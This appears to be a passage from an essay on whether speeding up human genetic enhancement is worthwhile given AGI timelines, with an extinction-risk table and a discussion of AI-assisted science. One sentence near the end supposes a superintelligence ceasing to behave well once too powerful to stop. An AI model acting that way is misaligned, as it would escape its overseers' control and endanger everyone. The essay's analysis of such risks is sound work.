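Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ* that genetic methods are "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. The case for working on them depends on AGI taking longer. A pause on AI only buys time, because theorists would keep making progress even under a ban on large training runs. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause to bailing water out of a leaking boat, which someone also has to repair. Benson-Tilsen spent seven years on alignment at MIRI and, according to Mother Jones, came to believe that nobody alive was smart enough to solve it.

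The argument for speeding up enhancement rests on a simple calculation. Suppose that AGI would kill everyone, that it has a fixed chance of arriving each year, and that enhancement would eventually make humanity safe. Making humanity safe after 40 years instead of 50 would then save it in every case where AGI would have arrived between years 40 and 50. Benson-Tilsen calculates this benefit for yearly chances of 5% and 10%. The table adds 20%, which is closer to Patel's forecast, and 2%, which might fit a halt to AGI development that works fairly well but could collapse.

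| Yearly chance that AGI arrives | No AGI for 40 years | No AGI for 50 years | Benefit of being safe ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |

Hardly anyone should assume a constant 20% chance of AGI each year, as the first row does, even if they expect AGI very soon. If AGI had not arrived by 2045, that would suggest that today's methods don't lead to it, and the yearly chance would fall. Someone who gives an 80% chance of AGI within ten years, and 2% a year after that, should put the benefit at 2 points, twice the figure in the 10% row.

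These figures are upper limits, because they would hold only if enhancement were certain to work and to help. If enhancement had a one-in-five chance of making humanity safe, each benefit would be a fifth as large. The figures also depend on supporters bringing the date forward by ten years, which is a lot to expect when the biology is slow. Even so, reducing the risk of extinction by a few tenths of a percentage point for $1 billion would be very good value.

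Benson-Tilsen also points out that few people work on speeding up enhancement, and asks whether a reader would rather be the third person doing so or the 3,000th in AI safety. This is a good reason for a few more people to join the field, whatever its chances, but a weak reason for large numbers to leave AI safety or regulation. The commenter on *New cause area* suggested building a safe AI first and then using it to develop enhancement. That would be much faster if alignment were feasible, but Benson-Tilsen thinks achieving alignment in 15 years is about as feasible as a moon landing would have been for the ancient Greeks.

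Another of Benson-Tilsen's arguments has weakened since. *FAQ* says that nobody should be very confident of AGI within 15 years, because today's AI mostly copies thinking humans have already done and is poor at producing good new concepts. In November 2026, however, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. This conjecture about prime numbers had gone unproven since 1859, so Claude had no human proof to copy. AGI may still need some further idea, but there is less reason to count on a long wait.

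### AI as a faster kind of enhancement

Bostrom said that his reasoning also applies to non-biological ways of improving thought. Bostrom and Sandberg count external devices that process information as cognitive enhancement, and they judged that computing had produced the largest gains so far. In this broad sense, scientists who work with AI are already enhanced, without the wait for a new generation to grow up. Their experience is an early test of whether more problem-solving power makes people more competent overall.

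AI has greatly increased that power in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified the proof a day after its release, according to the community's statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Because a computer could do the checking, mathematicians did not have to spend years on it.

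Few other fields have such a check. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If those hours came out of a 40-hour week, the scientists were working about 1.2 times as fast. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

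Existential risk looks more like the second case than the first. No computer can certify that rivals will keep a treaty, or that a superintelligence will still behave well once it is too powerful to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares object to leaving alignment to AI partly because they think nobody could tell a safe proposal from an unsafe one. If they are right, AI will produce more and more ideas about alignment while the number of people able to judge them hardly grows.

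Better judges would be worth more when there are more proposals to judge, which might strengthen the case for enhancing humans. But AI assistance, the help that could come soonest, speeds up the development of AI, leaving less time for enhanced children to grow up. It could also bring a genetic method sooner, perhaps by years, but a child would still need about two decades to become a researcher.
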